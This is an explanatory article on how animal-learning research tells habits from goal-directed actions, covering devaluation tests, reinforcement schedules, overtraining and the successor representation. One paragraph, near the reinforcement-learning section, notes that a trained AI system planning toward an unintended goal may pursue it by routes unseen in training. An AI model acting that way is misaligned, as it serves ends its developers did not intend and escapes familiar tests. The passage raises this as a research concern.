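# Habitual and goal-directed control in animal learning, and the successor representation

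## Two ways an action can be controlled

A learned action can be under habitual or goal-directed control. The standard example is a rat that has been trained to press a lever for food pellets in a small chamber. The food may have strengthened a link between the chamber and the movement, so that being in the chamber now triggers the pressing, whatever the food is currently worth to the rat. Psychologists call this kind of learned action a habit. Alternatively, the rat may have learned that pressing yields food, and press because it wants food. The pressing is then a goal-directed action, which an animal performs because it expects a particular outcome and currently wants it.

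A stimulus (S) is anything in the situation that the animal can detect, such as a tone, a light or the chamber itself. The response (R) is the act, here a press, and the outcome (O) is what follows it, here a pellet. A reinforcer is an outcome that makes the response more likely in future, and reinforcement is the delivery of a reinforcer. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes a habit as an S-R association and traces goal-directed action to an R-O association, in which the animal has learned what the response produces. Both associations lead to the same movement in the same place, so ordinary pressing does not reveal which one controls it. Experimenters have to change something, usually the value of the food, and see whether the pressing changes.

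### The law of effect

The stimulus-response explanation goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who shut cats in boxes with trick latches. At first the cats pawed and explored until the door opened. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* recounts that after repeated trials they opened it quickly, without exploring.

Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, explained such learning by the law of effect. An animal may make several responses to the same situation. Those that bring satisfaction immediately or very soon become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour rather than feelings, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. Delay matters a great deal on this account. If turning a button opened four boxes after 1, 5, 50 and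 500 seconds respectively, Thorndike wrote, a cat would learn fastest in the 1-second box and would almost certainly never form the habit in the 500-second one.

Thorndike added a law of exercise, under which repetition itself strengthens a connection. A response that the animal makes often but that brings little satisfaction may become more strongly connected to the situation than a satisfying response that it makes rarely. He argued that these two laws account for all learning, including cases that others attributed to imitation or reasoning.

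Purpose plays no part in Thorndike's scheme. He rejected the idea that needing a certain behaviour helps to create it. In his view, a difficulty acts only as a stimulus, and relief only strengthens the connection that brought it. Food strengthens the link between situation and response, but the animal learns only that link. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, Thorndike's animals came, roughly speaking, to "feel like" making a particular response in a particular situation, without expecting anything.

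The law of effect is still used, but no longer as an explanation of all behaviour. Bouton finds it useful for thinking about how habits form, but points out that it cannot explain why a rat presses less for a food that has since become unpleasant to it. Even for habits, the law leaves open whether reward makes behaviour more uniform. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) treats this as much less certain than the claim that reward makes behaviour more frequent, which it takes as axiomatic. In some studies the variants of a rewarded act disappear, while in others even the dominant form keeps becoming more and less common.

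### Tolman and latent learning

Early twentieth-century stimulus-response theorists compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought this account was far too simple. He proposed that a rat learning a maze forms a map of it, now called a cognitive map, and uses it to find its way. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces the modern distinction between habitual and goal-directed control to this dispute.

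The best-known evidence for Tolman's side is latent learning, which does not show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, summarises the classic experiment, which Tolman and his colleague Honzik published in 1930. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze. One group found food at the end from the first day and steadily got faster. Another never found food and improved little. The third found food only from the eleventh day, after which it caught up with the first group and even ran faster. These rats seem to have been learning the layout all along, because if learning depended on food strengthening responses, ten days without food should have left them well behind.

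The experiment is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and listed several persistent errors, including the claims that latent learning proves unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement and that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation. The unfed rats improved a little, which *Tell me why* attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. But the rats that received food late also got out of the maze on each of their ten unfed days, so their early learning had some reinforcement too.

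Later work also found that the kind of exploration matters. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later appear. Other rats explored for a matched time, and the experimenters lifted them out from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned the route to food better than rats with no exploration, but those that had ended each trial at the future food site did best. A rat's knowledge of a maze, it appears, carries traces of how the rat moved through it. (One could also say that removal from the maze had rewarded arriving at that spot, which would explain the advantage of the best group, though not why the others beat the unexposed rats.)

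Tolman's other famous result has been harder to replicate. In 1946 he, Ritchie and Kalish trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked the route and offered a fan of 18 new paths. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and 9 took the next most popular path. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 47 experiments of this design, including the original, and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. More often, the animals chose a path next to the old route (32% of experiments) or had no preference (26%). No difference in method that Duvelle and Grieves examined explains why Tolman's result differs from the rest. There is also some doubt about what Tolman meant by a map. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his 1948 paper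 on the subject as a break with behaviourism badly distorts it.

Dolan and Dayan describe a lever-pressing experiment that supports the second explanation more clearly. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for either plain water or a sodium solution. They were not short of salt, so the sodium did not matter to them. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt and let them press the lever without delivering any liquid. The rats that had earned the sodium solution pressed more than those that had earned water. They must have learned that pressing produced sodium before they had any need for it, and used that knowledge when they needed salt.

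Based on such results, Dolan and Dayan set two conditions for calling behaviour goal-directed. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of how the act relates to its consequences, and the animal must want the outcome when it chooses. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

### Schedules of reinforcement

Experimenters rarely reward every press. They follow a schedule, a rule for which presses produce a pellet, and the schedule affects whether a habit forms.

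On a ratio schedule, an animal earns a reward by making a required number of responses. In one procedure that Bouton reviews, every fifth press earned a pellet. On a random ratio schedule, the required number varies around an average. On an interval schedule, the animal earns a reward for its first response after some time has passed. In another procedure that Bouton reviews, the interval varied randomly around an average of 30 seconds, and presses before it ended earned nothing.

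How much reward an animal gets depends more closely on how much it responds under a ratio schedule than under an interval schedule. If a rat must press five times per pellet, going from 10 to 20 presses a minute increases its reward from two pellets a minute to four. On the 30-second interval schedule, it can get only about two pellets a minute however fast it presses, and the same increase in pressing raises its reward by less than a tenth.

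### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Tolman's generation could not say precisely how much a rat would need to know or compute to solve a maze. Reinforcement learning later provided a way to do so. It is a body of theory, drawn from artificial intelligence, control theory and statistics, about how systems can learn to choose actions that bring reward. The system that chooses, whether a rat or a program, is called the agent. The notation below follows Menezes and colleagues.

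- A state, *s*, is the situation the agent is in, such as a particular junction in a maze.
- An action, *a*, is something the agent can do there, such as turning left.
- The transition probability, *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- The reward, *R*(*s*), is the immediate worth of a state, say 1 for the box with food in it and 0 for everywhere else.
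- A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.
- The value of an action, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on.

Written out, with E for the average over what might happen, the value is

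*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + … ], where *s*₀ = *s* and the first action is *a*.

If food worth 1 lies three steps away and γ is 0.9, it contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, to the value of setting off towards it. With γ at 0.5 it contributes only 0.125, and a small reward close by could outweigh it.

Reward, *R*(*s*), depends on the animal's needs as well as on the place. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty rat. The two kinds of control differ in their response when *R*(*s*) changes. An agent that works out values afresh will change its behaviour, but an agent that relies on what it stored earlier will not, at least until it has tried the old action and experienced the new result.

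### From fixed responses to planning

In these terms, Thorndike's bond is a stored policy that specifies what to do in a given state, with no record of where the action leads. An agent that plans has instead learned a model of which actions lead to which states. It builds a tree of possible futures from its current state and searches it for the course of action with the highest value. Dolan and Dayan think the two are probably ends of a spectrum, with plenty in between.

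Some agents store the long-run value of each action and look it up when they choose. They are more discriminating than a reflex, but the stored values don't include where the reward comes from. The successor representation, which Menezes and colleagues place on a middle ground, stores a prediction of which states the agent will visit and how often, giving less weight to later visits, and combines it with current rewards when the agent chooses. Planners also differ in how many steps ahead they look. A single animal may run more than one process at a time. *A theory of actions and habits*, by Pérez and Dickinson, presents a model in which the strength of a response is the sum of contributions from a goal-directed system and a habit system, so a response can be partly habitual.

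Neither kind of control is better in general. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) describe a trade-off. Looking up a stored value takes little computation but is inflexible, while planning takes far more computation but can adjust to a change before the agent has experienced its consequences. With enough experience in a stable environment, both can settle on the same good behaviour, but they differ when something changes. A commuter who plans will take a newly opened shortcut on hearing of it, whereas one who drives home by habit may pass the turning for weeks.

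Observers easily miss the possibility that an action is habitual. Gershman and colleagues showed people an agent that had taken the same route home either two or eight times, then opened a shortcut. In the two-trip group, 94% predicted that the agent would take the shortcut, compared with 86% in the eight-trip group. More repetition made people slightly more likely to expect a habit, but most still assumed that the agent was planning.

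A central question in this field is whether continued training makes an agent more goal-directed or more habitual, and what that depends on. Training pressure here means the direction in which repeated reward or error signals change how an agent chooses. Thorndike's law of exercise implied that this direction is towards fixed responses. Tolman's school found signs of the same thing in rats, which often hesitate at a junction and look back and forth, as if considering the options, but do so less as they learn the maze. The textbook view is still that behaviour starts goal-directed and becomes habitual with long practice. However, Bouton disputes that habit is a permanent endpoint, and practice does not produce habits in every task.

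The answer matters for artificial intelligence because developers also train many AI systems with repeated reward or error signals. A system that has learned a set of responses will tend to repeat them when circumstances change, even if they no longer serve any purpose. A system that plans towards a goal will look for new ways to reach it, possibly including ways that nobody saw during training. This is useful if the goal is the one its developers intended and dangerous if it is not. Tests that use only familiar situations may not distinguish the two kinds of system.

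## How experiments tell a habit from a goal-directed action

In the salt experiment above, the experimenters made an outcome more valuable after training. Most later experiments instead use outcome devaluation, in which the experimenter makes a reward unwanted after training, then tests whether the animal does less of the action that used to earn it. If the animal does less of it, it must have learned what the action produced. If it carries on as before, researchers usually conclude that the action has become a habit.

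### The devaluation procedure

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, gives the rat pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After a few of these pairings, the rat refuses the pellets. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts presses in an extinction test, a session in which pressing earns nothing.

The lever has to be absent while illness makes the food less valuable to the rat. Otherwise the rat might associate the illness with the lever or with pressing, and press less even if it doesn't know what pressing produces. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that the reward's value changes in this procedure without the rat performing the act.

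The extinction test is the most important part of the design. Pressing delivers no pellets during the test, so the rat has to rely on what it learned earlier. If pressing still delivered pellets, a rat that pressed purely out of habit would soon press less, because the pellets now disgust it and would punish each press. A goal-directed rat would also press less, because it knows what pressing produces. The experimenter could not tell the two apart, as Nelson (2006) points out in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*.

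Rats also press less in extinction because pressing no longer produces food, so the experimenter needs a control group. In the design Bouton describes, control rats receive the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so they have been just as ill but have no reason to dislike the pellets. If the rats that had food and illness together press less than these controls, a general after-effect of illness cannot explain the difference.

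Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press for a chocolate or vanilla nutrition drink. Each mouse had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour it had earned before one test, and to the other flavour before another. Both tests lasted ten minutes and gave no reward. The other flavour served as a control, because a full mouse might press less for any food. To check that mice could tell the flavours apart, Manusky and colleagues let a separate group of eight fill up on one flavour, and these mice then drank more of the other.

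Satiety wears off, so an experimenter can test the same animal in both conditions. But Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, warn that being full may act as a change of context and bring back goal-directed control. Researchers looking for habits therefore generally prefer to devalue the food by pairing it with illness.

### Adams and Dickinson's experiments

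At first, devaluing the reward did not seem to affect responding in extinction. Nelson describes an experiment that Adams published in 1980. Rats pressed for sucrose pellets over five days, first earning a pellet for every press and then on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds. Adams then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets. In extinction, these rats pressed as much as the controls. They pressed less once pressing earned pellets again, so they had acquired the aversion but had not used it to decide whether to press. A stimulus-response theorist would have expected this pattern.

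Adams and Dickinson (1981) got a different result in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. In two experiments, hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received a second food whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and in strict alternation within each session in the second. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group to the free food.

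This is a stricter control than separating pellets from illness, because both groups disliked one of the two foods and differed only in whether pressing had produced that food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction. Later tests, in which the rats could acquire the response again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

A pure stimulus-response account cannot easily explain this difference, because food had strengthened pressing in both groups and neither group had become ill from pressing. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced. Nelson suggests the amount or type of training may explain why Adams's earlier rats behaved differently. The rats in the 1981 experiments had earned only 100 rewards, half of them on a ratio schedule.

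### Incentive learning

An animal may also need to find out that its food has lost value. Suppose a rat drinks sucrose and then becomes ill. If the sucrose now signals illness, the rat should immediately avoid working for it. Or the rat might discover the change only when it next tastes the sucrose and finds it disgusting. Learning what an outcome is worth by consuming it is called incentive learning.

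Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, review experiments designed to separate these possibilities. Thirsty rats pressed for sucrose in a single session, then received one injection of lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. The immediate injection reduced pressing in extinction only if the rats had tasted the sucrose again before the test. (With several pairings of food and illness, a rat gets this experience during the devaluation itself.)

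Something similar happens with hunger and thirst. According to Dickinson and Balleine's *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994), an animal must experience an outcome in a given motivational state to learn its value in that state. A rat that has only eaten pellets when hungry may therefore keep pressing for them when full, even if its pressing is goal-directed.

Rescorla's experiments in the early 1990s seemed to contradict this. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one of the foods was paired with illness once, the rats performed the action that had earned it less often, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues think the distance between the action and the food explains the discrepancy. In their own earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the food. Devaluation immediately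 reduced panel pushing, even when lever pressing did not change. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so pressing and pulling came closer to the food.

To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sucrose. Half received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. In extinction the next day, the immediate group performed the second act less than the delayed group, but the first act just as often. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half then tasted sucrose again while the others had water. Tasting sucrose reduced the first act without further affecting the second. An experimenter who measures an early step in a sequence without first letting the animal taste the devalued food could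 therefore easily mistake an out-of-date preference for a habit.

### Contingency degradation and omission

Devaluation reduces an outcome's value. Two other tests keep the outcome valuable but change what the animal has to do to get it.

In contingency degradation, the experimenter weakens the connection between the act and the reward, often by giving free rewards. A simple measure of the connection is

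Δ*P* = *P*(reward | press) − *P*(reward | no press).

If a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, Δ*P* is 0.10. If the experimenter then adds free pellets in 10% of the seconds without a press, Δ*P* falls to zero. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, but the rat would now get just as many pellets without pressing. A goal-directed rat should press less once it learns this. A habit built up by pairing presses with pellets should persist, because the pairings continue.

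An omission procedure makes the action counterproductive. In Manusky and colleagues' version, the drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each lever press restarted the 20-second wait. A mouse could get three rewards a minute by leaving the lever alone, but would get none if it pressed every 15 seconds. The next day, a ten-minute test without rewards measured how well the mice remembered the new rule.

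Free rewards can reduce pressing for other reasons, such as drawing the animal to the place where food arrives. Nelson describes an experiment by Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) that used two levers to deal with this problem. Rats had learned to press both levers for pellets and could continue to do so. The experimenters then added sucrose at random times, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press less on the lever that delayed sucrose than on the other. A general effect of free sucrose would have reduced pressing on both levers.

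These tests concern what animals know about the effects of their actions, the belief criterion from the previous section. Devaluation requires an animal to combine that knowledge with an up-to-date desire, so a problem with either could cause a failure. Degradation and omission require new learning, so an animal that adapts slowly may be a slow learner rather than a creature of habit. In an omission test, even a habit might weaken because presses no longer bring immediate reward. Devaluation followed by extinction is therefore a cleaner test of what the animal already knew. Watson and colleagues report that insensitivity to devaluation and to degraded contingency are both hallmarks of habit, but that most studies rely mainly on devaluation.

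### Calculating a devaluation index

Animals differ a lot in how fast they press, so researchers often turn the result into a proportion. Manusky and colleagues used

devaluation index = presses when devalued / (presses when devalued + presses when valued).

An index of 0.5 means devaluation made no difference, and 0 means the animal completely stopped pressing for the devalued reward. Many human studies instead subtract the number of responses for the devalued reward from the number for the valued one. The invented results below show why the choice matters.

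| Animal | Presses, valued | Presses, devalued | Difference | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| B | 150 | 110 | 40 | 0.42 |
| C | 60 | 58 | 2 | 0.49 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.38 |

Animals A and B have the same difference score, but A cut its pressing by two thirds and B by only about a quarter. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting difference scores for how much an animal tends to press. Animal C looks habitual. Animal D looks more goal-directed than B, but it pressed only eight times in total, and shifting one press from valued to devalued would have put it at exactly 0.5.

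An index between 0 and 0.5 is hard to interpret even with many presses. B may have pressed partly out of habit, or its pressing may have been entirely goal-directed because it still liked the food somewhat.

### The problem with defining a habit by a null result

A difference in responding between the valued and devalued conditions is evidence that an act is goal-directed. The standard evidence for a habit is the lack of a difference, but an experiment can fail to find one for many other reasons. Watson and colleagues point out that the animal may be confused, may never have learned which act earns which reward, or may be trying out other responses because the rewards have stopped.

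*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* applies this objection to research on drug users. It counts 11 devaluation tests of the theory that addiction is a habit, and eight of them went against the theory. It argues that disengagement from the task can explain the other three, because participants who had disengaged knew little about what their responses earned.

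The devaluation may also be too weak. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that some apparent habits in people were goal-directed attempts to get food they still wanted. Or an act may serve a goal the experimenter has not thought of. Watson and colleagues cite De Houwer's suggestion that regular cinema-goers may eat stale popcorn because they think popcorn completes the experience, not because the cinema triggers eating.

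Small experiments make the problem worse. Suppose devaluation reduces pressing from 10 to 7 presses a minute, and the standard deviation within each group is 4. With eight rats in each group, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/8) = 2. The true effect is then only 1.5 standard errors, so most experiments of this size would not find a significant difference, and researchers could report a habit in rats that were goal-directed. With 32 rats in each group, the standard error is 1, and most experiments would find the difference.

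The difference between pressing rates for the valued and devalued outcomes is often largest near the start of the test, before extinction has reduced both. Watson and colleagues warn that averaging over a longer period can therefore make a null result more likely, and they recommend showing how both rates change during the test.

Some of these problems have fairly good solutions. A rewarded test afterwards can show whether the animal dislikes the food, as it did for Adams's rats, though Vázquez-Millán and colleagues stress that this check has to work for each individual, not just for the group average. Researchers can also use a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data and can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent. One experiment in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* tested whether longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation.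 The Bayes factor was 3.96 against such an effect, so the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence.

When devaluation does not change an animal's behavior, probably the best way to tell a habit from confusion is to make the effect reappear. Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in one brain region of mice that had been insensitive to devaluation, and the mice became sensitive to it. This would be difficult to explain if the mice had never learned what pressing earned or could not tell that the drink had lost value. A Bayes factor cannot distinguish a habit from confusion, and few experiments include a manipulation that restores the effect.

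### Looking for positive signs of habit

A more direct approach is to look for the stimulus-response link itself. Watson and colleagues describe an experiment by Colwill (1994) in which rats learned to poke their noses into a hole during one signal and pull a handle during another, both for the same reward. The rats then learned, without signals, to press a lever for sucrose and pull a chain for polycose, another carbohydrate. Finally, nose poking earned sucrose and handle pulling earned polycose, again without signals.

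In the test, the signal for nose poking selectively affected lever pressing, and the signal for handle pulling selectively affected chain pulling, although neither signal had ever accompanied sucrose or polycose. The signal for nose poking probably activated the representation of nose poking, which activated the representation of sucrose, and this affected lever pressing, which had also earned sucrose. The first step requires a link between a stimulus and a response. The result is good evidence that such links exist, but it does not show that one controls a rat's behavior whenever the rat ignores devaluation.

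Other researchers look for interference from an old response. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) changed the correct keys for some familiar symbols. People who had practiced the original keys extensively tended to make the old response if they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but could avoid it with more time. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes a task that measures habit by how much people slow down when the best choice changes, even if they still choose correctly. Both measures can detect a learned tendency that a person overrides, which an ordinary devaluation test would miss.

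In rats, researchers have used speed, fluency and a lack of hesitation as signs of habit. Smith and Graybiel (2013) found that rats that kept running towards a devalued food in a maze also ran faster and turned their heads less at the junction, much like Tolman's experienced rats. But on their own, these signs could equally indicate skill. A pianist may play a piece quickly and fluently, yet stop at once if asked. Watson and colleagues suggest using separate names for habits that are insensitive to devaluation and for well-practised sequences.

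The same action may be habitual on some occasions and goal-directed on others. Halbout and colleagues (2019) divided rats' lever presses into those followed by a check of the food tray and those that were not. Devaluation reduced the presses without a check but not the press-and-check sequences. Because the overall pressing rate declined, the standard test would have classified all the presses as goal-directed.

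## What extended training does to rats and mice

Adams and Dickinson's rats had earned only 100 rewards when devaluation reduced their pressing. Adams (1982) tested whether longer training would change the result. During training, his rats earned a sucrose pellet with every press, for a total of either 100 or 500 pellets. Devaluation reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 pellets, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats with no aversion to the pellets.

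Overtraining is training that continues long after the animal performs reliably. Adams's comparison does not show which part of the extra training mattered, because rats that earn 500 pellets one press at a time also press more and spend longer in the chamber. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports the same pattern in normal rats, which were sensitive to devaluation after limited training and insensitive after extended training. Bouton reports that about 360 pairings of press and pellet can produce a habit if the rats have a lever available throughout long sessions.

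### Overtraining in mice

Manusky and colleagues varied only the length of training. Many experiments compare animals trained on a ratio schedule with animals trained on an interval schedule, so the schedule could explain any difference. In this experiment, every mouse first earned a drink with each press until it had made 50 presses in an hour on two consecutive days, which took about five days on average. After a day on a 15-second interval schedule, all the mice moved to a 30-second one. One group stayed on it for two days and the other for seven.

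Devaluation greatly reduced pressing in the two-day mice but made no significant difference in the seven-day mice. In the omission test, where each press postponed the next drink, the seven-day mice pressed more than the two-day mice and so earned fewer drinks. They also pressed more in the unrewarded test the next day. All the mice had further practice between tests, so the two-day group had more than two days of interval training by the omission test, but it still adapted.

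Manusky and colleagues restored sensitivity to devaluation by silencing the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Silencing it also made overtrained mice adapt to the omission rule, while overtrained controls still did not. All 39 mice in this experiment received the silencing drug, but it could act only on those whose brain cells carried an added receptor, so a general effect of the drug cannot explain the difference. The two experiments are not fully independent evidence for the overtraining result, because the 27 mice used to compare training lengths included controls from the silencing experiment.

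### Long training without habits

Thrailkill and colleagues (2018) trained rats for far longer without producing a habit. Bouton writes that pressing earned pellets only during a 30-second tone, on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds. The rats learned this well, pressing 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and no more than 10 times a minute outside it. Separate groups had 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and devaluation reduced pressing in all of them. The rats with 66 sessions had earned about 1,054 pellets, roughly three times as many as can produce a habit when the lever is always available.

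On ratio schedules, longer training may even strengthen goal-directed control. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) tested this with some rats on a fixed ratio and others on a random ratio. Early in training, the groups differed in how closely presses and rewards followed one another, which Garr and colleagues thought might affect how quickly goal-directed control grew. Both groups ended up with equivalent control, which appeared to grow with training. But ratio training does not always prevent habits, since Adams's rats formed them when each press earned one pellet, which is a kind of ratio schedule. Few researchers have varied the length of training on ratio schedules, and it is unclear why these results differ.

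Giving a rat two actions that earn different foods also tends to preserve goal-directed control. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) reviews several examples. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats extensively on two such actions in separate sessions, and the rats remained sensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave rats two levers at the same time, each earning a different food on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds, and these rats were still goal-directed after extensive training. Other rats had one lever and received the second food for free, and their pressing became habitual. Both groups ate both foods, so dietary variety cannot explain the difference. When both levers earned the same food, extensive training made the rats insensitive to devaluation.

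In some experiments, the effect of training reverses as training continues. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained rats on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds and tested them after 2, 8, 16 or 31 half-hour sessions. They devalued the pellets by satiety, with ordinary chow as the comparison food. Only the rats with 16 sessions were sensitive to devaluation. Comparing only two groups could therefore have suggested that training makes rats goal-directed (2 and 16 sessions) or the opposite (16 and 31).

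The early insensitivity was probably not a habit. Iguchi and colleagues also offered the rats a choice between the familiar lever and an unfamiliar one. After two sessions, the rats showed no reliable preference, whereas after 31 they pressed almost only the familiar lever. They suggest that the least experienced rats were still exploring. They also mention that their albino strain may learn slowly, since other experimenters have found sensitivity to devaluation after less training.

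The insensitivity to devaluation after 31 sessions is also uncertain. The ten rats tested then had also been tested after 16 sessions, so they had already pressed without reward. Devaluation had no significant effect on them (*p* = 0.18), but ten rats are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar early pattern in a 2020 experiment by Garr and others. After moderate training, rats were sensitive to devaluation on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds but not on one averaging 45 seconds. With further training, rats on the 45-second schedule became sensitive too. Some animals seem to need more experience to learn what their pressing produces, especially if food is infrequent. Insensitivity in an early test may therefore reflect incomplete learning rather than a habit.

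### The correlation between pressing and reward

Anthony Dickinson proposed that habits depend on how strongly an animal's rate of lever pressing correlates with its rate of reward. Ratio schedules keep the correlation strong, so the rat learns that pressing produces food. Interval schedules weaken it, and the link between situation and response comes to control the rat's behavior. In support of this, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that pressing was more sensitive to devaluation after ratio training than after interval training.

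Pérez and Dickinson (2020) turned the idea into a quantitative model. The animal's short-term memory divides recent experience into samples of time and records the number of presses and rewards in each. Goal-directed control then depends on the correlation between the two:

*r* = covariance(presses, rewards) / [SD(presses) × SD(rewards)],

where SD is the standard deviation across samples. The correlation requires variation in pressing. If a rat always presses at the same rate, its memory contains no information about what would happen if it pressed more or less.

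Overtraining could produce habits because practice tends to make pressing steadier, which weakens the correlation a rat experiences between pressing and food. Suppose each press has a one-in-five chance of earning a pellet, and a rat averages 20 presses per sample. If the standard deviation of its pressing is 10, the correlation is about 0.75. If practice reduces the standard deviation to 2, the correlation falls to about 0.22, even though the schedule has not changed, because chance now causes most of the variation in rewards.

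It could also explain Kosaki and Dickinson's result. A rat with two levers keeps switching between them. While it presses one, it doesn't press the other or get that lever's food. Pressing and food therefore stay correlated for each lever, even if the rat presses steadily on whichever one it is using.

Some evidence from people supports this as well. In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed asked students to invest in imaginary countries by pressing a key, then told them that one country's currency had collapsed. When he varied the relationship between response rate and reward, the collapse reduced responding only if the relationship was strong and the students varied their responding enough to notice it.

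However, correlation cannot explain all the animal results. When every press earns a pellet, as in Adams's experiment, the numbers of presses and pellets in a sample are equal, so the correlation is perfect whenever pressing varies at all. The theory can explain the habits of Adams's rats only if their pressing became completely regular, or if the habit system contributed so much to their pressing that any remaining goal-directed part was too small to detect. Garr and colleagues' ratio results are also hard to reconcile with the theory. On a fixed ratio, the number of rewards closely follows the number of presses, while on a random ratio chance weakens the correlation, particularly once pressing is steady. One might therefore expect the random-ratio rats to become less goal-directed, but control was equivalent in the two groups.

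The results on interval schedules led Reed to doubt that correlation is the only cause. He proposes that animals and people respond in bursts, in which the situation triggers the first response as a habit and the later responses are goal-directed. Ratio schedules produce more responses per burst, so devaluation has a larger effect on the total number of responses. On this view, ratio and interval schedules might differ mainly in their mixture of habitual and goal-directed responses. Reed's evidence comes from people, and when he wrote, nobody had tested how devaluation affects the two kinds of response separately in animals.

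### Predictable reward and attention

Bouton proposes that an action becomes a habit when its reward is so predictable that the animal stops paying attention to what it is doing. The idea came from trying to explain why Thrailkill and colleagues' rats remained goal-directed for 66 sessions. The interval before a reward became available varied, so about half of the 30-second tones ended without a reward.

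Thrailkill and colleagues tested whether this mattered by first lengthening the tone to eight minutes, which guaranteed that the rats would earn pellets during every tone. Extended training now produced a habit. But an eight-minute tone also allows a long, unbroken period of pressing, so they went back to 30-second tones and compared two groups with the same total number of response-reward pairings. One group could earn at least one pellet during every tone, and the other earned pellets during only half of the tones. The first group formed a habit, while the second stayed goal-directed.

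The correlation theory has difficulty explaining this. In both groups, pressing earned food during the tone but not at other times, so pressing and reward were clearly related. A simple version of the theory predicts that neither group would easily form a habit.

The proposal borrows a rule from Pearce and Hall's theory of learning, in which an animal attends to a signal in proportion to how much the last outcome surprised it. In a simplified form,

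attention = |λ − *V*|,

where λ is 1 if a reward arrived and 0 if it did not, and *V* is the reward the animal expected. If food always follows the tone, *V* approaches 1 and attention approaches zero. If food follows half of the tones, *V* settles at around 0.5, and each tone produces a surprise of about 0.5 whether food arrives or not. Experiments on rats and people support this rule for attention to signals. Bouton extends it to attention to the animal's own behaviour, but the habit experiments measured pressing, and attention is an inference from it.

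Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, tested predictability within the same animals. They trained rats with two levers and two signals, each signal combining a sound and a light. Only the left lever earned sucrose pellets during one signal, and only the right lever did during the other. After six sessions on interval schedules, the rats were insensitive to devaluation. They still chose the correct lever for each signal, so they had evidently learned the task, and confusion is unlikely to explain their insensitivity. The schedules allowed roughly 430 pellets in total, or about 215 per lever, so a habit does not always require long training.

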